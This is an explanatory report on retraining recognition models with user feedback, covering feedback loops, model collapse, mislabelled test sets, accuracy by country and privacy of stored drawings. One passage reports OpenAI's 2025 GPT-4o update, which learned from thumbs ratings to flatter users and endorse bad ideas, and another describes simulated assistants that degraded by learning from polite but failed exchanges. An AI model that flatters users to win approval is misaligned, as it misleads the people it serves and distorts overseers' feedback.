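$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss rises away from its lowest point, and $\beta$ how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining settles if users react mildly enough to changes in the model. If that factor is 0.5, at most about 3% of the distance remains after five rounds.

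If users react strongly to the model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. The convergence condition also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, so an operator can't check the condition for a real recogniser.

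A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. In another of their examples, a coin's chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 77% produces heads 77% of the time, so retraining changes nothing. A forecast of 90% produces heads only 80% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because it makes the coin more predictable. A drawing game could likewise improve its accuracy by teaching players to draw every telephone alike.

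Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is large. Suppose that the average outcome for an input $x$ is

$$s(x) + b\,h(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the part that doesn't depend on the model, $h(x)$ is the model's current prediction and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Retraining makes this sum the next prediction. If $b$ is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at $s(x)/(1-b)$, which is twice the real signal when $b$ is 0.5 and ten times when it is 0.9. If $b$ is 1 or more, they grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions, of strength $\delta$, divides each new prediction by $1+\delta$, and retraining then settles whenever the size of $b$ is below $1+\delta$.

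The predictions end up on the wrong scale, but they still rank the inputs correctly if the feedback is equally strong for every input. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. A model that is repeatedly retrained still ends up ranking the items by quality.

This result assumes a model flexible enough to treat every input separately, and unlimited data that excludes no kind of input entirely. Under these conditions, it doesn't matter if some inputs, such as handsets, become rarer. Filtering on the recognised flag can break the last condition, because it removes every drawing of a kind the network never recognises. With the cow-like dogs, the filter changes both how often a drawing appears and which labels go with it.

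### When suggestions become labels

An app that suggests answers has a more direct feedback loop, which Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round of their set-up, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels $k$ more, and the operator retrains on everything collected so far.

They illustrate the danger with photos of female healthcare workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, that give no clue which is which. The best guess for every photo is "nurse", so the model labels them all that way. If half of the new labels come from the model, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% towards 83%, and if all of them do, it rises towards 100%. A model that instead labelled a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" would be wrong more often but would keep the share at 67%.

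Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the drift. Suppose that the share of some answer in a model's predictions never differs from its share in the training data by more than $\delta$, and that this gap doesn't grow as data accumulate. Then however many rounds follow, the predictions differ from the original human labels by at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If 80% of the new labels come from the model, the limit is five times $\delta$. If half do, it is twice $\delta$.

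They tested this on small photos in ten categories, with dogs making up half the photos. After 90 rounds, the share of photos that the model labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. A dog is easy to tell from a truck, so the model rarely had to default to the most common label.

The results were very different for photos of activities such as cooking, where the model also had to label the person's gender. In categories where around 70% of the people were female, the first model labeled people female 90% of the time. With a gap of 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the 90% had risen to 97% when most labels came from the model and to 95% when half did. In categories with mostly male labels, the predictions drifted toward male.

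In the dog experiment, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points because the training set was growing, even as the bias grew. An operator tracking only accuracy would have missed the bias. In a plant app, the species most at risk are those that look like a more common one in a typical photo. The app suggests the common name, users accept it, and the rare species loses examples in every round. Pl@ntNet's cap on the model's vote only partly limits this loop.

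### Models trained on their own output

In the extreme case, a model produces all of its next training set. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Over successive generations, a generative model first loses the rare cases and then most of the variety in the original data.

Chance alone can eliminate a rare kind of drawing. Suppose one drawing in 1,000 shows a rotary phone, and each generation of the model trains on 1,000 drawings made by the previous one. A given batch has a 37% chance of containing no rotary phone. If that happens, no later generation can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model by training each version on text from the one before. Performance fell over the generations, but it degraded only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of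 the original text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with keeping it. They trained successive generations of language models, starting with simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error rose each time. When they added the output to everything collected before, including the original stories, the error stayed level or fell. For a model that generated faces, keeping the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

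Keeping old data doesn't always help as much. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed.

Hardt's calculations suggest that keeping all the old training data can also slow a recovery. If 20% of each new batch is fresh real data and the rest is the model's own output, training only on the newest batch leaves 11% of the first model's error after ten rounds. Keeping every batch leaves 66%, if the starting pool was the size of one batch. Hardt's calculation starts from a model that is wrong, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues started from real data worth protecting. The sensible policy is therefore to keep the old examples that people labelled independently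 and discard the model's old suggestions.

Full collapse is unlikely in a recogniser, because people keep making the drawings and photos it trains on. It can still get worse at rare cases, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare subsets falls early in model collapse.

### A year of nightly retraining

These theories barely cover what happens when a model retrains every night on the reactions of people who may be wrong or merely polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this in 127 simulated runs lasting from 14 days to a year. The learners were small language models acting as assistants, not recognition models, but few other experiments follow a model through so many updates.

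In most runs the model worked in a simulated online shop. Each day it attempted 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user commented on each result. A "judge" then chose which attempts to learn from, and at night the program trained the model on those attempts and some recent earlier ones. The score, which started at about 13, is the average reward out of 100 on 50 shopping tasks that the model never trained on. The table shows the first experiment, with five runs planned for each judge.

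| Judge | How it picked the attempts | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | the benchmark's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | the user's explicit praise, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | its own review of the attempt | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | its own review plus the user's reaction | 23 |
| None | no training | 14 |

Models that judged their own output improved quickly and then declined. By day 7 they averaged 55 when judging without the user's words and 45 when judging with them, and by day 14 every run had fallen below its day-7 score. In a separate set of year-long runs, models that judged their own output with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and finished the year at 5. A model that learned from the true outcome finished at 61.

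Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a small model that read only the user's request and reaction and stayed fixed during a run. It worked fairly well when users reacted plainly. But when the simulated users behaved more like people, three of five runs collapsed to scores of 0 to 3 on the first day. The judge had mistaken some remarks for signs of success, such as warm thanks for trying from shoppers who then left with nothing.

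The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single attempt in which the user politely gave up on the first night. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from had failed. This may be because they learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp did not test that.

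The same judge did much worse in a customer-service benchmark, where customers cannot see the database that shows whether the assistant did what they asked. It identified their thanks correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose for training, the customer had thanked the assistant for a task it had failed. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. Training on the true outcome also lowered its result, to 13%, apparently because most successful examples came from one easy type of task. Kongsilp did only three runs of each kind, so the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance, and did not run a model without training for comparison.

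Among the 97 two-week shop runs that trained at least once, those with a larger share of failed attempts in their training data tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome. It is also partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The first night is better evidence because every run began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with the separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run had never learned from anything.

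Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. Kongsilp designed the shop's users, and the models learned little there beyond completing a purchase, so a "collapse" meant that a model had stopped buying. A recogniser with thousands of examples per category will not unlearn its task because of one bad label.

The difference between the two benchmarks does apply to recognition models. A Quick, Draw! player knows whether "camel" is the right guess because the game gave them the word. Someone who asks an app to name a plant can't tell whether the answer is right, like the customer who can't see the database.

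### What production systems report

Companies that retrain on user feedback tend to report success, but most of them measure whether people use or accept the output, not whether it is correct.

Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite the company's figures of more than 400 million requests a day and a new round of data collection and training every 1.5 to 2 hours. One resulting model showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests was the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. But showing fewer suggestions creates a selection effect, since the system learns nothing about those it no longer shows.

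*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations. Of the eight versions released to the public, seven increased user engagement in week-long tests against a baseline. The best raised engagement depth by 19.4%. That measure fits Meta's purpose, but a model can be engaging without being accurate.

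Meta took its main training signal from trained annotators who compared responses, because Nie and colleagues found behavioural signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five user signals and kept two, whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, which they used only to help select training examples. They also limited each character to at most 3% of the conversations, so that a few popular ones could not dominate the next version.

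Feedback buttons produce little data. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* that an NVIDIA assistant available to more than 30,000 employees received 495 thumbs-down and 729 thumbs-up ratings in three months. Employees asked it about 2,000 questions a week, so they rated roughly one answer in 20, and those who left ratings were probably not typical users.

Much of the feedback was also hard to interpret. A common failure was sending a question to the wrong part of the assistant, such as treating a question about vacation days as one about public holidays. A language model flagged 140 suspected cases, but only 32 were real. The paper reports a 77% detection rate for these errors, but 77% is the share of flags that were false alarms. The team added the 32 corrections to examples from answers that users had liked. A small model trained on part of this collection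 matched the 96% accuracy of one ten times its size and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26, so the feedback made this step faster but no more accurate.

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that investigates suspected fraud and retrains on cases the company's analysts have reviewed. Over 90 days, its performance dropped twice when fraudsters changed tactics, and recovered both times after updates. The analysts who use the system are also the people best able to tell whether its answers are right, which is rarely true of a public app's users.

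On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

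OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked flattery specifically. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

### Keeping a random sample

An operator can avoid losing the handsets by storing a random sample of all drawings, including those the network failed to recognise. If players draw a million telephones and the operator stores 1% at random, it gets 10,000 drawings, of which about 2,000 are handsets. The sample shows what people draw and how often the network recognises each kind. The operator can train on the sample directly or use it to correct the filtered set. Here, counting each handset in the filtered set 2.25 times restores their share to 20%, but somebody first has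 to identify which drawings show handsets.

The support for this is mostly theoretical. A random sample meets Hardt's condition that no kind of input may disappear, and Taori and Hashimoto give a formula for how much a steady supply of human labels limits the drift. Neither Hardt nor Taori and Hashimoto tested this on a drawing game.

The cost of labelling the sample depends on where the labels come from. Quick, Draw! has a prompt word for every drawing, whether or not the model recognised it, so its labels are nearly free. In a plant app, when the model gets a photo wrong, the user often cannot name the plant either, so the operator has to ask botanists. It may be able to afford labels for only a few hundred photos a month, and it should probably choose photos of species with close look-alikes.

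Even in a random sample, the network has cut many Quick, Draw! drawings short. The operator would have to switch off the guessing in a small share of rounds to see what people draw without the network's influence. Similarly, a system like Cursor Tab could occasionally show a suggestion that it would normally hold back.

### Recording what the model suggested

If the app stores its suggestions, the operator can tell which $m$ labels came from people and which $k$ came from the model. The operator can then leave the accepted suggestions out of training or give them less weight.

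Google's translation researchers had a similar problem, as Taori and Hashimoto recount. They worried that their own system's translations would come back from the web as training data, so they began to put a hidden mark in its output. An app can mark its model's suggestions more easily, since its own software displays them. In the dog experiment, reducing the model's share of new labels from 80% to 50% cut the drift by more than half. In the gender experiment, the same reduction made hardly any difference because the first model was already so biased. In such a case, the operator has to correct the model before letting any of its suggestions into the data.

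### Mixing in older data

Keeping 10% of the original text largely protected Shumailov and colleagues' model, but 10% is a useful figure rather than a rule. A recogniser needs older data for a different reason, to preserve categories missing from the latest batch. If nobody photographs snowdrops between May and December, a model trained only on the newest photos will get worse at recognising them.

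Which examples the operator keeps matters more than how many. Kongsilp's models also trained on recent examples every night, and the run that collapsed after one bad lesson stayed at zero for 60 days because it kept training on the bad examples. Keeping a permanent set of checked examples, with a fixed minimum for each category, avoids this. So does waiting to retrain until there are enough new examples, since one mistake has much less effect in a batch of a thousand than in a batch of three.

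### Staged release and rollback

Based on their experience at NVIDIA, Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing a new version to a small group first, watching accuracy, speed and feedback, and preparing to return to the old version. According to Behdin and colleagues, the ride-hailing company Lyft also tested a new system before releasing it worldwide. The system kept learning as it matched drivers to passengers, and Lyft ran extensive experiments that switched between it and the old one.

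Staged release catches only the problems that show up in what the operator measures. OpenAI's flattering update passed its trial with users because the trial measured whether they liked it. A recogniser trial that counts accepted suggestions has the same weakness, so the operator also needs labelled examples that no version of the model has influenced. It should also check the categories and groups of users that a feedback loop would damage first, and treat an expert's unease as a reason to delay release.

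An operator that has kept the old model can restore it quickly, as OpenAI did in about a day. But restoring the old model does not remove the data that users produced while the bad one was live. If a faulty plant recogniser suggests the wrong orchid for three days, the suggestions that users accepted stay in the database and can be used in the next round of training. An operator that stores the model's version number with every contribution can find these suggestions and leave them out.

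## Testing a new version on the people who will use it

Before releasing a new version, an operator needs to know whether it is better than the current one, which users it is better for, and whether the labels used to judge it are right. A single accuracy figure, computed on drawings set aside from the game, can mislead on all three.

### A test set with the game's own mistakes

The easiest way to get a test set is to set aside a small share of the stored drawings before training. These drawings come from the same players and prompts as the training examples, so they contain the same mistakes. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) makes this point about photo collections. If one in ten training drawings labelled "see saw" shows a saw, about one in ten test drawings with that label will too.

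A network scores higher on a test like this if it has learned the mistakes in the labels. In the invented example below, 1,000 of the 10,000 test drawings have wrong labels, and version B has learned more of the pattern behind the wrong labels than version A has.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 9,000 drawings with correct labels | 8,100 | 8,010 |
| Answers matching the wrong label on the other 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
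| Answers naming what those 1,000 really show | 600 | 400 |
| Accuracy on the stored labels | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy on corrected labels | 87.0% | 84.1% |

The operator would release version B, which is the worse one for anybody who wants to know what a drawing shows.

The same flaw can make cleaning look harmful. *Automated Cleanup* cites an experiment in which removing a tenth of the ImageNet training photos suspected of being mislabelled lowered accuracy on the validation photos. The network may have been learning something useful from the removed photos. But the validation labels contained similar errors, so it may instead have scored lower because it reproduced fewer of them. Only a test with checked labels could distinguish between these explanations.

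### Larger models and faulty labels

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 published networks for ImageNet and 13 for CIFAR-10. Correcting the labels hardly changed the networks' ranking on the full test sets. They then scored the networks on only the photos where most checkers had preferred a different label. NASNet-large, a big network, came first of 34 on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small one, went from last to first.

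They also worked out how common formerly mislabelled photos would have to be before the models' overall ranking changed. They raised the share of these photos by removing correctly labelled ones at random, and scored the models on corrected labels. On ImageNet the share started at 2.9%, and ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 at about 9%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 once the share had risen by 5 percentage points.

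The same measure is about 6% for the public Quick, Draw! drawings, if the 2,500 flagged drawings that workers checked are typical of all those flagged. That is close to both crossing points, but these depend on the networks and the kind of error, and nobody seems to have run the comparison on doodles.

The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence, because it depends on only 18 photos with a corrected label. ImageNet had 1,428, but the method may have favoured some networks there, because every corrected label started as a suggestion from a ResNet-50. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd, and ResNet-18, which has a similar design, probably benefited too. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open why large networks did worse. The large networks may fit systematic errors in the training labels more closely, or their designers may have tuned them to the faulty test.

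*BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests language models on code, argues that these reversals appeared only in test sets enriched with formerly mislabelled examples, and only because the networks had trained on data with the same errors. Many operators also train on data with the same errors as their test sets, since they use the same play data for both.

Newer work has better labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. On the new labels, networks trained in the usual way on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 points, while general-purpose multimodal models gained 5 to 6. The new scoring is more lenient for both kinds of model, because it accepts any of several objects in a photo. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026)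 reports a similar gap in a language task. The strongest language models gained ten points over successive label corrections, while older systems trained on labelled text gained barely one point in the step that isolates a single correction.

An operator that compares its own recogniser with a general-purpose model on stored labels will tend to underrate the general-purpose model, which never learned the quirks of the collection. Comparing two versions trained on the same data is safer. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) scored 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photos, with and without corrected labels. Correcting the labels moved the ten best classifiers by at most two places in the ranking.

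Guo also found that measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. Adding the newly found objects to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this rule still gave credit for matching original labels that were wrong. When only the objects that annotators had found counted as correct, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on photos with at least one such object. Guo advises reporting accuracy on the original and the corrected labels side by side.

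### Building an independent test set

Guo's main result is a reason to check the labels before testing on the drawings that the current network gets wrong, even though those are where a new version could improve. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels got the same 1,892 photos wrong. Of the ones that annotators could decide, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of ImageNet as a whole. Stricter selection raised the share of wrong labels by a factor of about 1.4 each time it halved the number of remaining photos.

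People can repair such a set. For ImageNet-A, another hard collection, annotators selected clear photos from those the models had failed on. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, which is no worse than ImageNet itself.

For a drawing game, it is better to start with a random sample of all rounds, including those where the network failed to guess the word. Several people then say what each drawing shows, without seeing the prompt word or the network's guess. Choosing among 345 categories takes longer than confirming one. At 20 seconds per answer, five answers per drawing and $7.20 an hour, 10,000 drawings would cost about $2,000. The operator should store the new label beside the prompt word, because the network still has to guess the prompt word in the live game. If users have accounts, the operator should also keep each user's drawings entirely in the training set or entirely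 in the test set. Otherwise the network may score well because it has learned a particular person's style.

People who check labels can misjudge objects they don't know. Someone who has never seen a British wall socket, for example, could mark a good drawing of one as an error. Volkov and colleagues' annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and the team warns that these annotators may have missed cultural nuance in categories such as the abaya.

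Checked test sets are small, so chance can affect the comparison. Suppose both versions see the same 5,000 drawings, and the new one corrects 225 of the old one's mistakes but makes 175 new ones. The net gain is 50 drawings, or one percentage point. If the versions were equally good, the 400 changes would split like coin tosses, and a gap of 50 or more would occur about once in 80 tries. Among 250 drawings from one country, the same rates would produce about 20 changes, split perhaps 11 to 9, which is too even to show that either version is better.

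### What people in different countries draw

A small country needs its own figure only if its people draw differently. The largest study of this, by Pera and colleagues, covers 2.6 billion drawings from 236 countries and territories. The United States supplied 41.3% of them, followed by Great Britain with 6.3% and Brazil with 4.4%. The top hundred countries and territories supplied 99.5%.

To stop American drawings from dominating, Pera and colleagues kept at most 10,000 drawings per concept from each of those hundred countries, which left 223 million. An image model turned every drawing into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped drawings with similar numbers. Most concepts had a few recurring forms. The doughnut had one, the watermelon nine and the crow, an outlier, 21. Drawings of things that people handle tended to form clearer groups.

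Two forms of one concept often look nothing alike. Only 6.3% of forms had another version of the same concept as their most similar-looking form in the collection. A recogniser can therefore do well on one form of a category and badly on another, and its overall accuracy for the category would not show this.

To compare countries, they measured how strongly each country favoured each form. Suppose that a share $p$ of one country's drawings of a concept take a certain form, and a share $q$ of everyone else's do. The odds ratio is then

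$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)},$$

which equals 1 if the country favours the form no more than the rest of the world does. If 60% of one country's phones were old handsets and 20% of everyone else's, the ratio would be 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. Countries with similar ratios across all concepts counted as similar. They formed regional groups, such as the English-speaking countries, South America and the post-Soviet states.

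Pera and colleagues compared these similarities with distances between countries' values and beliefs, taken from the World Values Survey. As an alternative measure, they translated the concepts' names into each country's main language and compared the words. The drawings matched the survey 32% more closely than the words did.

That figure is less reliable than it sounds. It comes from the analysis of a hundred countries, of which only 51 had usable survey data. Among the 50 largest countries the advantage shrank to about 4%, and among the 25 largest to 3%. In one check on the 50 largest, words tracked culture slightly better than drawings did. The word measure was also at a disadvantage because it treats Australia and the United States, which both speak English, as identical.

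Independent work also supports the regional pattern. In *Characterizing Variability in Shared Meaning through Millions of Sketches*, Lewis, Balamurugan and colleagues (2021) sampled 5.76 million drawings from 20 countries and found that people drew more alike if their countries were close in language, geography and culture. Smaller and less densely populated countries had more varied drawings. *Forma Fluens*, a project that overlays thousands of drawings of the same thing, found that people in India and Japan mostly drew a phone as an old handset, and that Japan and Taiwan were the only places where most people drew traffic lights horizontally.

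None of these projects measured how often the network recognised each country's drawings. Pera and colleagues could not, because their collection holds only drawings that the network had recognised. If the network rejected unfamiliar forms more often, the real differences between countries are larger than those they found. They also acknowledge that the players were mostly English-speaking and probably better off than average, and that an IP address does not always show where someone is.

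### Shoes and power outlets

Google's example of uneven recognition is the shoe. In the primary source, an August 2017 post, Jana and Lovejoy attributed the network's narrow recognition of shoes to the sneakers that filled its training data. They published no error rates and did not say how the network handled boots or sandals, so the claim that it recognised "only" sneakers rests on one sentence. They also said that the drawings came overwhelmingly from the United States and Europe because the game was available only in English.

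The power outlet example began with one player's complaint. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) cites a November 2016 Reddit post, in a forum for British grievances, by a player who had drawn a rectangular three-pin outlet that the game failed to recognise. That same month, Fortune (2016) reported that the game had guessed its reporter's power outlet before the reporter had drawn the sockets.

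Sattigeri and colleagues, at IBM, used the British and Canadian outlets in the public data to test a method for making data fairer. They trained a classifier to predict whether the game had recognised each drawing. Its error rate was 11.0% for British drawings and 5.1% for Canadian ones. These are the classifier's errors and not the game's, but they make it possible to work out the game's own rate. The classifier was wrong on 7.16% of the British drawings that the game had recognised and on 26.38% of those it had not. If $r$ is the share the game recognised, then

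$$0.0716\,r + 0.2638\,(1-r) = 0.1096,$$

which gives $r = 0.80$. The same sum for Canada gives 0.91. The game therefore failed on roughly 20% of British outlets and 9% of Canadian ones. Of the two other classifiers in the same experiment, one implies the same shares and the other implies 75% and 90%.

So the Reddit player had a point, but the network did recognise most British outlets. On average, the recognised British drawings looked like a single three-pin socket and the Canadian ones like a double socket with flat slots. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, because most British people don't call a socket a "power outlet", and some may have drawn a plug. The game cuts drawings short, and Lewis and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect some countries more than others. Given these results, that assumption is doubtful, at least for outlets.

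### Accuracy by group

A new version can improve overall while getting much worse for a small group. In this invented test, 95% of the outlets are American in style and 5% British:

| | Test drawings | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-style outlets | 9,500 | 90% | 92% |
| British-style outlets | 500 | 80% | 60% |
| All drawings | 10,000 | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Average of the two groups | | 85% | 76% |

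The new version gets 190 more American outlets right and 100 more British ones wrong, so overall accuracy rises by 0.9 points, but British players lose one in five of the rounds they used to win. If each group counts equally, average accuracy falls. Neither average is always the right one to use. An operator should publish each group's accuracy and number of drawings, because accuracy on a group of 20 drawings can shift 20 points by chance.

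Comparing the two versions on 345 categories in each of a hundred countries gives 34,500 results, too many to judge one by one, and hundreds would show a large fall in accuracy by chance. *Forma Fluens* kept only countries with at least 200,000 drawings in total and 1,000 in each category, which left 34. This protects against noise but excludes most countries. Since people in neighbouring countries tend to draw alike, an operator could instead pool countries with few drawings by region. It should choose the groups and the largest fall it will tolerate before it sees the results.

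Country is also only a proxy for what people draw. Operators could group the test drawings by form, with a clustering program like the one Pera and colleagues used, and measure accuracy on three-pin sockets wherever the players live. This would also work for operators that don't record location.

### Reweighting and capping the training data

If a group does badly because the network was trained on too few of its drawings, the operator can give each of those drawings more weight. The weight is the group's intended share of the training loss divided by its share of the drawings. If British outlets are 5% of the drawings and the operator wants them to count for half of the loss, each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and each American outlet gets 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53. Aiming for 20% instead gives weights of 4 and 0.84, which is probably wiser, because a weight of 10 also multiplies the effect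 of a wrong label by ten.

A cap limits how many drawings each group supplies, without changing their weights. If the 2.6 billion drawings were spread evenly across concepts, the United States contributed about 3.1 million per concept and Paraguay about 2,300. A limit of 10,000 per country for each concept cut that ratio from over 1,300 to 1 to about 4 to 1, but it also discarded more than nine-tenths of the collection. Pera and colleagues could accept that loss because they wanted to compare countries. An operator training a recogniser would usually do better to set a higher cap or use weights.

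Jana and Lovejoy recommended reweighting and adding more varied data, but did not report trying either on the shoes. If 1% of those 115,000 drawings showed other footwear, Google would have had 1,150 examples to give more weight. If almost nobody drew a sandal, reweighting would not help, and Google would have had to ask people to draw sandals. Either remedy may reduce accuracy on sneakers, so the operator has to rerun the test for every group after each change.

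### Comparing two versions live

Operators run an A/B test to see how players respond to a new version, which a stored test set cannot show. A random half of the players get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The split should be by player, not by round, because someone who plays both versions may carry habits from one to the other.

If the network recognises about 80% of drawings, detecting a one-point change reliably takes roughly 25,600 rounds per version by a standard rule of thumb, and more in practice because one person plays several rounds. Portugal supplied 0.4% of Pera and colleagues' drawings, so getting that many Portuguese rounds would take 6.4 million rounds per version worldwide. Quick, Draw! collected over two million recognised drawings a day on average and could have run such a test in about a week. A small plant app could not, and would have to use its stored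 test set to check how well a new version works for minorities among its users.

The measure can also be misleading. A version that makes more guesses per round will win more rounds even if it recognises drawings no better, so the operator should count wrong guesses too. In a plant app, users may accept a larger share of suggestions because the new version presents plausible names as more certain. A short test may also end before dissatisfied users stop using the app.

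A cautious operator may prefer to run the new version silently on live drawings while players see only the old version's guesses. Players aren't affected if the new version is bad, but the comparison favours the old one, because each successful round ends as soon as the old version guesses correctly. If the new version needed another half a second on that drawing, it is counted as failing, even if it would have been quicker on most others. To compare them fairly, the operator has to let a sample of players finish their drawings with the guessing switched off, and then replay the strokes to both versions.

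## Keeping, sharing and deleting contributions

Careful retraining and fair tests require detailed records of stroke timings, countries, devices and accounts, as well as old examples. These details also make it easier to identify contributors, and that risk grows the longer an operator keeps the records and the more people it shares them with.

### Whether a drawing is personal data

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft test for deciding when data is anonymous and therefore outside EU data protection law. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as personal if it relates to a human being and somebody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

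A Quick, Draw! drawing was almost certainly personal data for Google when it arrived. It relates to the player because it records something the player did. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice treated a candidate's exam answers as personal data and noted that a handwritten script also contains information about the handwriting. Google could also tell players apart, because it used their IP addresses to work out their country, and the EDPB lists IP addresses as an example of a unique identifier.

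Somebody who downloads the public files has no IP addresses. For such cases the EDPB proposes three checks:

- No record isolation: no unique combination of values in the data belongs to a single person.
- No linkage: nobody can connect a record with other information about the same person.
- No inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person from the data.

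Data that passes all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to look more closely.

The raw Quick, Draw! files fail the first check because each record has a time accurate to a fraction of a second, a country and a path that nobody else has drawn in quite the same way. It is also possible to link drawings by the same player, even though the files have no player field. The public files cover at most about six months of play. If Paraguay's share of them is the same as its share of the larger set, they contain about 15,000 Paraguayan drawings, or roughly 80 a day. Two that arrived within a minute of each other probably came from the same game or the same classroom. The size of a raw drawing gives another clue because, as Google notes, it depends on the device.

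Linking six doodles to one another is still far from identifying who drew them. The EDPB requires the chance of identification to be insignificant, not zero, and for most public drawings it probably is insignificant. The exceptions are drawings that contain writing, since a full name or a phone number identifies somebody. The EDPB would treat a collection that mixes such records with anonymous ones as personal data unless the holder handles the two separately. Removing written words therefore protects privacy as well as the labels.

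These rules may change. The consultation on the guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed redefining personal data, which made the EU's data protection bodies uneasy, the National Law Review reported. The member states agreed their position on October 21, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It also adopts the Commission's proposal on legitimate interest and AI. None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

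### What hand movements give away

People move their hands in recognisable ways. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez and Galbally (2016) had 100 people draw a doodle on a phone as a password, then compared the shape and movement of new attempts with stored ones. The equal error rate, at which the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, was 3% to 8% against other people's doodles. It rose to 21% or more against forgers who had seen the doodle drawn. Recognising a repeated password is easier than linking one person's drawings of different things. But Frank and colleagues (2013) got error rates of 2% to 4% from ordinary scrolling strokes by 41 people, even a week apart, so some of the signal does not depend on drawing the same thing.

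These error rates are low enough for unlocking a phone but much too high for finding one player among millions. Google's *What do 50 million drawings look like?* reports over 15 million contributors. A system that wrongly accepts 3% of strangers would match a drawing to about 450,000 contributors.

A program could also make a rough guess at a child's age from several drawings, because the children's drawings that Long and colleagues collected became steadily easier to recognise as the children got older.

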